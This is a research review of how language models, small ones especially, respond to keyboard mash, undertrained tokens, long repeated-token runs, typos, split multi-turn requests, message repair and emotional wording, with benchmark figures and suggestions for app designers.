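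The researchers estimated the rate of rare failures in steps. With Qwen3-14B, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 replies had at least 330 tokens. Among replies to variants of the prompts that produced them, the longest tenth had at least 562. After another round of variants, 39.4% of replies reached 20,000 tokens. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.394 gives an estimated 0.4% of replies reaching that length. About 99% of this model's replies to nonsense therefore stopped before 562 tokens, and about two in five of the rest reached 20,000. At 20 tokens a second, a 20,000-token reply takes almost 17 minutes. A limit of about 600 tokens would have prevented such replies and cut off very few normal ones.

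The long replies failed in different ways. DeepSeek's model wrote that it was confused and should stop, then produced nearly 18,000 more tokens. Qwen3.5-9B drafted a good request for clarification, labelled it final, then redrafted it repeatedly. Mistral's model wrote both sides of an invented conversation about the history of the United States. OLMo correctly described the input as looking like encoded text, then copied a Korean character from it thousands of times before switching to lion emoji.

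A model can loop in its reasoning and still give a sensible reply. GPT-OSS-20B repeated the word "Short" many times in its reasoning, then politely asked the user to rephrase. Users would not see this loop in an app that hides the reasoning, and a test that graded only the reply would miss it.

### Near-empty prompts and the chat template

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models prompts with almost no content, such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark. They left out the chat template, so the models continued the text. GPT-OSS models mostly wrote about programming and mathematics, and Llama models most often wrote literature. Of all the outputs, 6.8% contained repetition, which the study defined as a phrase of at least ten characters that appears at least five times in a row and fills at least 5% of the output. Over 96% of these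 continued to the length limit.

The rate was 10.3% for Qwen models and 1.9% for DeepSeek models. About 9% of the repetitive Qwen outputs included Chinese text, although the prompts were in English. With the usual chat template, models often gave a short reply asking what the user wanted. Assistants may therefore ask for clarification only because of the template, and a toy or speech aid built without it could respond to a single full stop with an essay.

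Kwon and Zou tested models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, but they report repetition by model family, not by size. Neither they nor Eshra and colleagues tested keyboard mash. Little is known yet about how often a phone-sized assistant invents a request or loops when someone types "asdkj".

### Barely trained tokens

A model's vocabulary can include tokens that almost never appeared in its training data. This can happen when developers build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. A username that is common in the tokenizer's text may become a single token, but if developers leave that text out of the training data, the model learns almost nothing about the token. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was a username.

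Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the model. If a token never appears in training, its embedding stays near its starting value, shrinks towards zero or moves in the same direction as the embeddings of other unused tokens, depending on the model's design. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these signs to find suspicious tokens. They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that would make an ordinary token very likely to come next. If the model gave the token a probability below 1%, they counted it as barely trained.

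The tests found 49 barely trained tokens in GPT-2 Medium (0.4 billion parameters), 67 in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) and 103 in Phi-2 (2.7 billion). Phi-2 uses the same tokenizer as the GPT-2 models, but it probably had more of these tokens because its training text differed more from the text used to build that tokenizer. Gemma 2B had 3,161, about 1.2% of its vocabulary, while Gemma 7B had 800. Size alone doesn't predict the number, since the larger model had more such tokens in the GPT-2 family but fewer in the Gemma family.

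Ordinary keyboard mash probably contains few undertrained tokens, because a string like "Gpsn" splits into single letters or short pieces that are common in training text. Stray pasted text is a more likely source, because it can include control characters and fragments of code. Land and Bartolo found that even the tab character appeared to be untrained in GPT-2.

Barely trained tokens may also have influenced the results for random strings. One prompt that Eshra and colleagues gave Phi-4-reasoning contained "ForCanBeConverted", and the model repeated a sentence about it until it reached the limit. Land and Bartolo had listed the same fragment as barely trained in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM2. They didn't test Phi-4-reasoning, so this is only a hint that some of the loops were reactions to particular tokens that hardly anyone would type.

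### Long runs of one token

Very long runs of one token can cause trouble even when the token is common. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues traced this to the way models treat the first token of a text (*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, 2025).

In a language model's attention layers, each token takes in a weighted mix of information from itself and earlier tokens. Many models give the first token an unusually large weight, which seems to help them write fluently. To do this, a model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, parts of the first layer make each token attend to tokens other than itself. The first token can attend only to itself because nothing comes before it, and this distinguishes it from the others. Specific neurons in a later layer respond to this difference by greatly enlarging the numbers that represent the first token.

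A long run of identical tokens defeats this method. For one token, the output of attention is in essence a weighted average

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1$$

where $v_j$ is the information from token $j$ and $a_j$ is its weight. If every token is the same, every $v_j$ equals the same $v$, and the average is $v$ whatever the weights. A token that stands alone also produces $v$, so the layer can't tell the two cases apart. Other words before the run make a difference at first, but it fades. If the weights were equal, ten words before a run of ten copies would receive half the weight, while ten words before a run of 1,000 would receive about 1%.

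When a prompt repeats a word many times, the model treats many of the copies as first tokens and gives them far too much attention, and its output drifts away from the request. In one example, a first-generation Llama model that received the word "poem" many times ended up writing about the United States in the 19th century. When the researchers switched off the neurons that produced unusually large values inside the model, those values shrank. A small change to the same neurons stopped the drift and moved scores on standard benchmarks by less than two points.

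The effect took 450 repeats to appear in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in Mistral and 4,000 in Llama 3. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the thresholds for small models could be quite different. Some words, such as "dust", didn't cause the effect in Llama 2 at all.

Ordinary typing, such as a frustrated "aaaaargh", is unlikely to reach these numbers. A tokenizer may pack several copies of a letter into one token. If it packs eight, 1,000 tokens would require 8,000 letters, or almost four and a half minutes of holding down a key on a keyboard that repeats 30 letters a second. That could happen by accident if something rests on the key.

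### Filtering mash before it reaches the model

An app can measure a message's perplexity before passing it to the model, and ask the user to rephrase if it exceeds a threshold. The letter figures above suggest that a held-down key would pass this check because its perplexity is very low. The check could also reject a rare surname, a booking code or a sentence in a language the model handles poorly, since these can have high perplexity. An app could catch held keys with a separate rule for long runs of one character.

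Another option is a small program that looks only at letter patterns. *Nostril* (Hucka, 2018) describes one that scores a string by how unusual its four-letter sequences are. It correctly classified 99.76% of a set of real names from source code and 91.70% of a million random strings. Each check takes 30 to 50 microseconds on a desktop computer, so it would add no noticeable delay.

These rates probably would not hold for chat, but if they did, and 10 messages in 1,000 were mash, the program would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag two or three of the other 990. Hucka reports in the documentation for *Nostril* that it does worse on junk typed by people than on random strings from software, and suggests this is because people use the home row a lot, and its letters are common in English words. The program can't judge strings of six characters or fewer, such as "gpsn", "asdfgh" and slang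 like "smh". It was also built for American English, so it might well flag a Welsh place name or Turkish typed without accents.

A filter that used the keyboard layout might do better on human mash. Aydın and colleagues built a classifier that uses the movement from one key to the next, and report that it successfully separates keysmashes from random strings and natural language. A filter like this would need the user's keyboard layout, since neighbouring letters on one keyboard may be far apart on another.

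The third option is a small language model trained to classify messages. The US National Center for Health Statistics built one called SANDS to find useless answers in surveys. It sorts answers into valid ones and four kinds of non-answer: gibberish, uncertainty, refusal and others that are probably unusable (Smith, Cibelli Hibben and colleagues, 2023, *Towards High-Quality Open-Ended Data*). *A Semi-Automated Nonresponse Detection for Surveys (SANDS) model for open-response data* (Cibelli Hibben, Smith and colleagues, 2023) reports that SANDS caught between 71% and 100% of non-answers, depending on the survey question, and accepted between 71% and 99% of valid answers. The detection rates cover all four kinds of non-answer together, so the rate for gibberish alone could be higher or lower.

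False alarms outnumbered correct flags on some questions. On a question about religion, the classifier flagged 1,250 answers, of which 952 were valid. It also flagged answers with typing errors, such as "Safty" on a question about social distancing. An example from Cibelli Hibben (2023) is "because i sdyaty jhome", which a person can easily read as "because I stayed home". People hit neighbouring keys both when they type in a hurry and when they mash the keyboard, so a filter strict enough to catch mash may also block input that a reader could understand.

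Safety filters can also block nonsense. When Eshra and colleagues sent their random strings to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial model, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Someone whose phone types random characters in their pocket might therefore get a warning about harmful content.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the app responds. If it silently drops the message, a person who uses a speech aid and often hits the wrong keys could lose much of what they say. If it asks "Did you mean to send that?" and offers a button to send the message anyway, the user can still send it with one tap. The app should also switch the filter off when it has just asked for a password, a serial number or a name.

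## Broken sentences and misspellings

Unlike keyboard mash, misspelt and broken messages are usually recoverable, unless the damage has removed something the model needs.

### Six kinds of damage

Telegraphic speech keeps the words that carry most of the meaning and drops small ones such as "the" and "to". People who use speech aids often write this way because every extra word takes effort. The table compares it with five other kinds of damage.

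| Damage | Example | Can a reader usually recover the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | set an alrm for seven | Yes |
| Missing word | what time does train leave | Yes, if the word only served the grammar |
| Shuffled words | an set alarm for seven | Yes, if the order didn't show who does what |
| Telegraphic speech | Mum phone tomorrow | Partly |
| Sentence cut off midway | remind me to buy | No |
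| Request spread over messages | book a table / for six / on Friday | Yes, once the last part arrives |

"Mum phone tomorrow" could mean that the user wants to phone Mum or that Mum is going to phone. A model can tell that the message is about a phone call with Mum, but it should ask who is calling.

Errors are most dangerous when the result still reads as a normal sentence. Dropping "not" from "do not send it" turns it into an order to send it. Swapping "Mum" and "Dad" in "tell Mum Dad is late" sends the message to the wrong parent. Someone who means to type "delete my photos from Tuesday" but hits send after "photos" has asked to delete all of their photos. These sentences contain no sign of the error, so the app should ask for confirmation before it does something the user can't undo.

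### How MulTypo imitates typing errors

To measure the effect of typos, researchers usually take questions with known answers and damage them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a program for this called MulTypo, which imitates the mistakes people make on physical keyboards in 12 languages. It works as follows:

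1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate. At a rate of 40%, a five-word sentence gets two typos.
2. Pick a word at random, favouring longer ones. Skip numbers, whether in digits or words, and words of one letter.
3. Pick a letter in that word. The first letter never changes. The second has a weight of 0.1 and the last a weight of 0.2, with the weights rising evenly in between.
4. Pick an edit. Replacing the letter, deleting it and swapping it with a neighbour each have a probability of 28.25%, and inserting an extra letter has 15.25%. New letters come from the next key to the left or right. A swap requires two letters that a touch typist types with different hands.
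5. If the edit is impossible or changes nothing, try another on the same word. If it works, halve the word's weight and go back to step 2 until there are enough typos or the program reaches its limit on attempts.

In step 2, the probability of picking a word $w$ with $|w|$ letters is at first

$$P(w) = \frac{\sqrt{|w|}}{\sum_{v}\sqrt{|v|}}$$

where the sum covers all the words that the program may pick. In "remind me to call grandma", the square roots add up to about 9.92. "Grandma" has seven letters and a square root of 2.65, so its probability is 27%, while "me" has 14%. The letter weights in "grandma" are 0, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20, so the "m" has a probability of 20%. Replacing it gives "grandna". Deleting it gives "granda", which means grandfather in parts of Scotland and Ireland, so a single missing letter could change who gets the call. After either typo, the probability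 of picking "grandma" again falls to 15%.

Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge whether the typos in 30 sentences looked natural. Half the sentences came from MulTypo and half from a naive program that makes the same four edits but ignores the keyboard layout. In English, people judged the typos natural in an average of 10 of the 15 MulTypo sentences and fewer than 5 of the 15 naive ones. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic.

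MulTypo doesn't imitate touchscreens or autocorrect. A phone's autocorrect often turns a typo into a correctly spelled wrong word, so results with MulTypo are only a rough guide to how a model handles the text a phone assistant receives.

### How 18 models handled the typos

Zhao and colleagues tested nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each as a base model and in an instruction-tuned version, at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. The five tasks were reading comprehension, general knowledge, mathematical word problems, translation, and inference, which here means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers damaged the questions but not the task instructions around them. At a rate of 10%, the instruction-tuned models retained these shares of their clean scores, averaged over tasks and languages:

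| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 90.1% (1 billion) | 94.3% (4 billion) | 96.3% (12 billion) |
| OLMo 2 | 90.5% (1 billion) | 92.1% (7 billion) | 95.7% (13 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 94.3% (1.7 billion) | 91.8% (4 billion) | 94.3% (8 billion) |

Larger models retained more in the Gemma and OLMo families, but the smallest Qwen model retained as much as the largest. Size makes a much bigger difference to the scores themselves. With typos, the smallest Gemma model averaged 21.5 and the largest 59.1.

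The effect of typos also depended on the task. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models' inference scores hardly changed. On the mathematical problems, their accuracy fell from about 40% on clean text to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%. This is plausible, since misreading any one detail of a word problem can lead to a wrong answer. Including up to five worked examples in the prompt raised the Gemma and Qwen models' scores, but the gap between clean and damaged questions stayed about the same.

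Instruction tuning raised scores on both clean and damaged text. But in many cases the instruction-tuned models lost at least as many points on damaged text as their base versions did, which Zhao and colleagues describe as brittleness. On the mathematical problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at a typo rate of 40%. Some of this is because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. The results are good evidence that ordinary instruction tuning doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it makes models worse at reading typos.

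The kind of typo made a large difference. In a further test, the researchers gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B three kinds of damage: naive typos, MulTypo's, and real ones that Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, had collected from Wikipedia's edit history. Its scores on the mathematical problems were:

| Typo rate | Naive typos | Wikipedia typos | MulTypo |
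|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos are easier because models have already seen similar ones in pre-training. That can't be the full explanation, because the real typos from Wikipedia would then have been the easiest, and they were harder than MulTypo's. Some of the difference may come from which words the typos hit. The Wikipedia collection includes some typos that turn one word into another, which can change the meaning. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, and a maths problem is still solvable with a typo in "piece", but not if "three" has turned into something else. Either way, a test that damages letters at random probably makes a model look worse than it would with real users, although the three kinds of typo gave similar results on the inference task.

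### Real typos from Wikipedia

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues built their collection by searching Wikipedia's edit history for pairs of words that differed by one letter. They found 9,370 pairs in English and between 3,300 and 15,000 in each of five other languages. They then trained nine models with about 0.2 to 13 billion parameters for specific tasks and replaced up to four words in each test sentence with misspelt versions. To test how well models found names in text, they used simulated keyboard errors, because the collection contained few misspelt names.

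The models lost between 2.3 and 4.3 percentage points on average. Five of them belong to the mT5 family, which makes it possible to compare sizes within one design. The 13-billion-parameter version had the smallest average drop, at 2.27 points, but the 300-million-parameter version came second, at 2.47. The smallest model also had the lowest clean score on the inference task, so retention is a fairer measure there:

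| mT5 version (parameters) | Clean accuracy on inference | Accuracy with typos | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 69.1% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| 580 million | 79.5% | 73.6% | 92.6% |
| 1.2 billion | 83.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| 3.7 billion | 86.0% | 80.9% | 94.0% |
| 13 billion | 87.3% | 82.9% | 95.0% |

A model more than 40 times larger retained only 1.5 percentage points more. As in the MulTypo test, size had a small effect on robustness and a large one on accuracy.

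Zhao and colleagues found English among the languages least affected by typos, while Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found that typos reduced performance more in English than in most other languages. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute their result to the test data, which had almost twice as many misspelled verbs in English as in the other languages they checked. Misspelling a verb usually does more harm than misspelling "the", so comparisons between languages are not very informative unless the typos affect similar words.

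### Voice commands with typos and swapped words

A voice assistant has to match each request, such as "Set an alarm for 7am", to one of a fixed list of commands before it can act. Researchers call this intent classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compares 41 models with 135 million to 9 billion parameters on this task. It tests robustness on 500 requests with 60 possible intents. Its averages cover the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right, half of which are small language models.

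Typos lowered scores by far the most, by 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points among the models discussed. Swapping neighbouring words lowered them by 2.2 points on average and 6.4 at most, and removing punctuation made almost no difference. Converting the text to lower case changed none of the 28 models' scores, which suggests that the requests were already in lower case, so this test probably doesn't show how capital letters affect the models.

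The small effect of swapping words may also be specific to this task. "Tell Mum Dad is late" and "tell Dad Mum is late" have the same intent, sending a message, so a model could label both correctly without identifying the recipient. It would need to identify the recipient to send the message.

Accuracy on clean requests was a poor guide to accuracy with typos:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with typos | Retention |
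|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 60.1% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8% | 61.9% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 61.1% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9% | 50% |

The top three models are more than nine points apart on clean text but less than two points apart with typos. None of the four is a small language model. Ganesh and colleagues tested only one random set of typos, and a drop of 1.3 points is just six or seven requests. A second set could easily change the order of the top three, though it is unlikely to bring the DeepSeek model into that group.

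Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also tested intent classification, and most of their models lost less than one point. Their test had only seven intents, and they trained the models for it. Ganesh and colleagues tested models without such training on 60 intents. If an app has only a few commands and its developers can train the model on them, typos may hardly matter.

### Scrambled words

According to a popular internet meme, people can read words with scrambled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Such scrambling may be an obstacle for a language model because it can make two words identical. "Form" and "from" have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between, so a scrambled version could stand for either.

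Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, found that few English words share their first letter, last letter and set of middle letters with another word. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, only 1,372 of almost 1.1 million distinct words do, or about 0.12%. If all the letters can move, as when "listen" becomes "silent", the number rises to 13,904, or about 1.3%.

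Context usually settles which word the writer meant. The researchers hid the ambiguous words in 2.55 million sentences and had BERT, an older model that fills in gaps, choose between the possible words. It chose correctly 96.6% of the time. It did badly on a few pairs, choosing "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time when "spectre" was correct. In one sentence it preferred "Enrique" to "enquire". The rest of each sentence was intact, so the test measures how much information the context holds, not how well a model reads a message in which every word is scrambled.

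Sperduti and Moreo also trained miniature versions of BERT from scratch on scrambled text, with the middle letters of each word in alphabetical order. With four times as much training, this model reached an average score of 0.709 on a set of language tasks, against 0.712 for one trained on clean text. A version with all the letters in alphabetical order stayed at about 0.69 however long it was trained. Keeping the first and last letters in place therefore seems to preserve information that the other letters can't replace. A small chat model has had no such training, and scrambling also changes how its tokenizer splits a word, so it could still misread text that in principle contains enough information to be understood.

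### When typos seemed to improve a score

In one small experiment, Claude Haiku appeared to write better code when the instructions contained more typos. Researchers added typos to the tasks in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and tested several Claude models on them. As the typo rate rose to 16%, Claude Opus's accuracy fell by 9%, while that of Haiku, a smaller model of undisclosed size, rose by 22%.

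Haiku's replies became shorter as the typos increased, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that harder-to-read text makes it work harder. None of the small models they tried from other families improved with typos. On two other benchmarks, Haiku did worse with typos, as one would expect.

Haiku's apparent improvement with more typos came from the grading program. Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one reply, and the program graded only the last one. With more typos, Haiku switched to writing a single block in about 20% of cases, so the program graded the right code more often. When the researchers counted every block, the improvement disappeared. Changing the grader alone raised Haiku's score from 31% to 53%, a bigger change than most of the typo effects in this section.

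Any test of damaged input can go wrong like this, because the damage may change the form of a reply as well as its quality. A model that answers correctly but adds "I think you meant..." could fail a test that accepts only the bare answer. A surprising score, especially an improvement, is therefore worth checking against some of the replies.

Typo rates from different studies aren't comparable either. At the 16% setting in this experiment, about half the words in a sample sentence contained errors, whereas a MulTypo rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words.

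### Requests split over several messages

People often send a request in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle this by splitting 600 complete requests into short parts. A language model played the user and revealed at most one part per message. If the tested model gave a wrong answer, the conversation continued until it answered correctly or the parts ran out, so it often had several attempts.

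One of the requests is about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Jay gains 12 an hour, so the answer is 5 hours. If the melting comes last in the request, a model may already have answered "3 hours" and has to correct it.

All 15 models did worse when a request was split across several messages, with an average drop of 39% relative to the complete request. When they received all the parts as a list in one message, they retained 95% of their performance, so the splitting causes most of the loss and the rewording very little. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the open models, retained 92% with the list and 62.5% with separate messages. In a further experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did worse even when the request was split into only two parts.

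Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. The models also give too much weight to the first and last messages. Results became much less consistent, and a model's better and worse attempts at the same request differed by about 50 points on average.

Later work found the same problem in a small model. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.2 3B, and each lost at least 31% of its performance on mathematical problems. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports drops for all five models it covers, and the size of the drop depends on the task and the model. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), letting a model look up documents improves its answers but doesn't remove the drop.

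Splitting a spoken request into several pieces can also lower accuracy. *SCB* (2026) compares four commercial speech systems on whole and split requests. Accuracy was 5 points lower on the split requests for GPT-4o Realtime and 15 to 25 points lower for the other three. However, GPT-4o Realtime scored 76.6% on the split requests and 70% on the original wording, so the size of the loss depends on which complete version the split requests are compared with.

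An app can reduce the problem by repeating the user's earlier messages along with each new one. When Laban and colleagues did this with GPT-4o mini, its average score rose from 50.4 to 61.8, still far below the 86.8 it reached with complete requests. Repeating everything once at the end raised the score to 66.5, but there is no way to know in advance which message will be the last.

Chen and colleagues instead trained the models to wait. They first taught each model to ask for missing details, but this made the models abstain needlessly. They then trained each model to answer a request split across several messages as it would have answered the same request in one message. After this second stage, the models reached 92–100% of their original single-message performance on the mathematical problems.

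*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) introduces a test of whether a model waits for the right length of time before answering. The test has 423 conversations, with a label on every user message showing whether the request is complete yet. In about a fifth of the original conversations, the request was complete early on, so a model can't pass by always waiting until the end.

The parts in the snowball example are fluent sentences such as "He can make 20 snowballs per hour". Someone using a speech aid might send "snowballs 20 hour" instead, which combines a split request with telegraphic speech. Such messages could well cause larger drops than those above.

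### Repairing a message before answering it

An app can correct a message before the model answers, either with a spelling corrector or by asking the model to rewrite it. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, tried the second approach on instructions for simple tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They searched for the edits that would do the most harm, so the damage was worse than accidental typos would be. The models were Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large, which has about 0.8 billion parameters. The table shows how much of their clean accuracy they lost on average:

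| Method | Damaged letters | Replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| The model rewrites the instruction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| A program swaps in more predictable words | 11.0% | 18.2% |

Rewriting removed about four-fifths of the loss from damaged letters but only a quarter of the loss from replaced words. Replaced words are harder to repair because each one is a real word, so a spelling corrector would find no errors. In one example, "the given pair of sentences" became "the made coupling of condemns", where "condemns" replaces "sentences" in the courtroom sense. Tuning the model on damaged instructions reduced the loss from replaced words further, to 7.2%.

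The program that replaced important words with more predictable ones, lowering the instruction's perplexity, made things worse. The most predictable word isn't always the one the writer meant, which is a risk with any repair. A corrector trained on text where "granda" is rare may change it to "grandma", and the call will go to the wrong person. If "varnopril" never appeared in that text, the corrector may change it to the name of a real drug, and the model will then give accurate information about the wrong medicine. A corrector could also replace an invented word in a child's story with an ordinary one.

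Agrawal and colleagues protected some words by listing them in the repair prompt and telling the model not to change them. An app could do the same with numbers, passwords, medicine names and the names in a user's contacts. It could also give the model both the original message and the corrected one, so that a wrong correction doesn't erase what the user typed.

Repairing lightly damaged messages can improve results only a little. With one typo in every ten words, the small models in Zhao and colleagues' test still kept 90–94% of their scores on clean text. Repair could recover at most the remaining 6–10%, and wrong corrections would reduce that gain. Rewriting also means running the model twice, which takes more time and battery power on a phone. It makes more sense for badly damaged messages. If such a message asks the app to do something, the app can show its interpretation before acting,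 for example "Call Grandma?"

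## Emotional sounds and emotional wording

People type sounds such as "ugh" to restore some of the tone of voice that writing leaves out. These messages aren't requests, so they can't be repaired the way a broken request often can.

### Sounds, statements and framing

Emotional sounds in writing include interjections ("ugh"), stretched words ("sooorry"), typed laughter ("hahaha") and screams ("aaaargh"). Capitals and emoji convey emotion in a similar way. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), which classifies such cues in short social media posts, explains that readers interpret them by social convention, because spelling can't reproduce a voice. For example, a reader has to know the convention to recognize that "Oh GREAT" can be sarcastic.

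A statement of feeling, such as "I'm scared", uses ordinary words, so a model needs only a normal vocabulary to understand it. Emotional framing is emotional wording around a task that has an answer, as in "Ugh, what's 15% of this stupid bill?" The answer should be the same as if the question were asked calmly.

Stretching a word can change its meaning as well as its strength. According to *Hahahahaha, Duuuuude, Yeeessss!* (2019), a study of tweets, "huuuuuge" is a stronger "huge", but "suuuuure" implies sarcasm. If an assistant asks "Shall I send this to your boss?" and the user types "suuuuure", a spelling corrector that shortens the word to "sure" would make a sarcastic refusal look like permission.

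### What "aaaaaaa" means

The same run of letters can be a scream, a joke or a stuck key, and only the context shows which:

| What came before "aaaaaaa" | Likely meaning | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I got the job" | Delight | Congratulations! |
| "my essay just vanished" | Panic | Let's try to get it back. Which app were you using? |
| "say something in ghost" | A joke | Wooooo! |
| Nothing | Unclear | Is that a good "aaaaaaa" or a bad one? |

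The number of letters helps show the meaning only at the extremes. Thousands of letters suggest that something is resting on the keyboard, and runs that long can also disrupt the model. A run of about four to forty letters could have any of these meanings. An app could tell a held key from repeated taps by their timing, but a model usually receives only the text.

### How models read stretched words and interjections

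Most of the evidence on stretched words comes from sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive or negative. Wang and Dragut (2026), in *The Overlooked Repetitive Lengthening Form in Sentiment Analysis*, collected 850,000 sentences with repeated letters ("loooove") or repeated punctuation ("amazing!!!!!") from reviews and tweets. About 13% of the tweets contained one or the other. Models had to judge from a single sentence whether the whole review or tweet was positive. For comparison, they also judged a sentence without any stretching from the same text:

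| Reader | Accuracy with stretching | Accuracy without stretching |
|---|---|---|
| T5 Base | 83.2% | 81.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 79.6% | 77.6% |
| RoBERTa Large | 85.9% | 84.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.3% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| People | 90.0% | 85.5% |

The first three models each have fewer than half a billion parameters and already had training in sentiment analysis. They did slightly better on the stretched sentences, but this doesn't show that they understood the stretching. The two sentences in each pair also had different wording, and people probably stretch words where they give their opinion most plainly. A better test would compare "I loooove it" with "I love it".

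Wang and Dragut also measured each word's importance by removing it and seeing how much the model's error changed. In the three smallest models, words with repeated letters received only 7–11% of the total importance. An even split in a twelve-word sentence would give each word about 8%, so the models may have treated "loooove" much like any other word. Words with repeated punctuation received 20–49%.

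Simple systems can sometimes handle stretched spellings. Sperduti and Moreo mention a 2020 study in which two older methods, which represent each word as a list of numbers, worked well on forms such as "sooorry".

Naming the emotion in a text is harder than deciding whether the text is positive. In *EmoLoom-2B*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-1.8B-Chat to label emotions in online comments and conversations. The model scored 0.35 out of 1 on macro-F1, which averages the results for all the emotions so that rare ones count as much as common ones. It scored 0.31 on conversations from a different collection. The model always answered in the correct format, so an app could easily treat a wrong label as reliable.

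Informal spelling in other languages adds to the difficulty. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) includes the message "Mm nimeboeka acha ni lale gud 9t", which mixes Swahili and English and means roughly "I'm bored, let me sleep, goodnight". On messages like this, models such as Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B were worse than GPT-4 at interpreting the context and handling the noisy spelling.

Research on interjections often uses recorded speech. *Beyond Words* (2025) trains models to recognise spoken interjections so that people can use them as shortcuts. For example, a user could say "aha" to make a device carry on, or "uh-oh" to make it ask what went wrong. A chat app could treat typed interjections the same way, but there seems to be no published test of how small chat models reply to "ugh" on its own.

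### Emotional framing and accuracy

In 2023, *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* introduced EmotionPrompt, which adds emotional phrases to a prompt to get better answers. Newer tests have found little benefit. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), encouraging phrases written by people made the largest difference, raising accuracy by 2.2%, while angry ones lowered it by 0.1%.

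In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence in front of questions from six benchmarks. One was "Ugh, this whole scenario is just grossing me out already." The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-14B, scored 93.9% on the math word problems without such a sentence and between 93.7% and 94.2% with one. Stronger wording, such as "extremely afraid" instead of "afraid", made little further difference on medical questions. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no single emotion consistently helped.

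Emotional wording does more harm when it runs through the question itself. Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026), in *TEMPER*, rewrote 900 mathematics and science problems in six emotional styles and checked that the rewriting kept the numbers and relationships. They tested 18 models, four of them small. The table shows results for the small models and two larger ones on 400 mathematical word problems:

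| Model | Original | Emotional version | Retention | Emotional version made neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.2% | 29.0% | 82% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.8% | 56.9% | 94% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.5% | 64.5% | 87% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 86.2% | 79.1% | 92% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.0% | 78.5% | 93% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 95.8% | 99% | 95.8% |

In one problem, Elvis drives west from home for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles an hour, and the model has to work out how far from home he ends up. The answer is 3 × 18, or 54 miles. Qwen2.5 3B solved the plain version. When the wording was changed to begin with "Ugh" and describe the trips as "disgusting" and "nauseating", the model multiplied 13 by 18 and answered 234, the total distance driven.

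Unusual wording alone doesn't seem to explain the loss. Neutral paraphrases of about the same length changed scores by only about one point, sometimes up and sometimes down, and rewriting the problems in archaic or bureaucratic language caused no drop. Text with disgusting details but no emotion words lowered scores by about 3.5 points. Across all the models and problems, disgust lowered scores the most, by 6.4 points, and joy the least, by 1.9. Vivid, unpleasant details probably distract a model from the relevant facts.

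The effect may be exaggerated, because Dokme and colleagues chose the version of each problem that differed most from the original. An ordinary "ugh" in front of a question is closer to the sentences that Zhao, Yang and colleagues used, which did almost no harm. However, they tested no small models, so a 1-billion-parameter model might still be sensitive to an "ugh".

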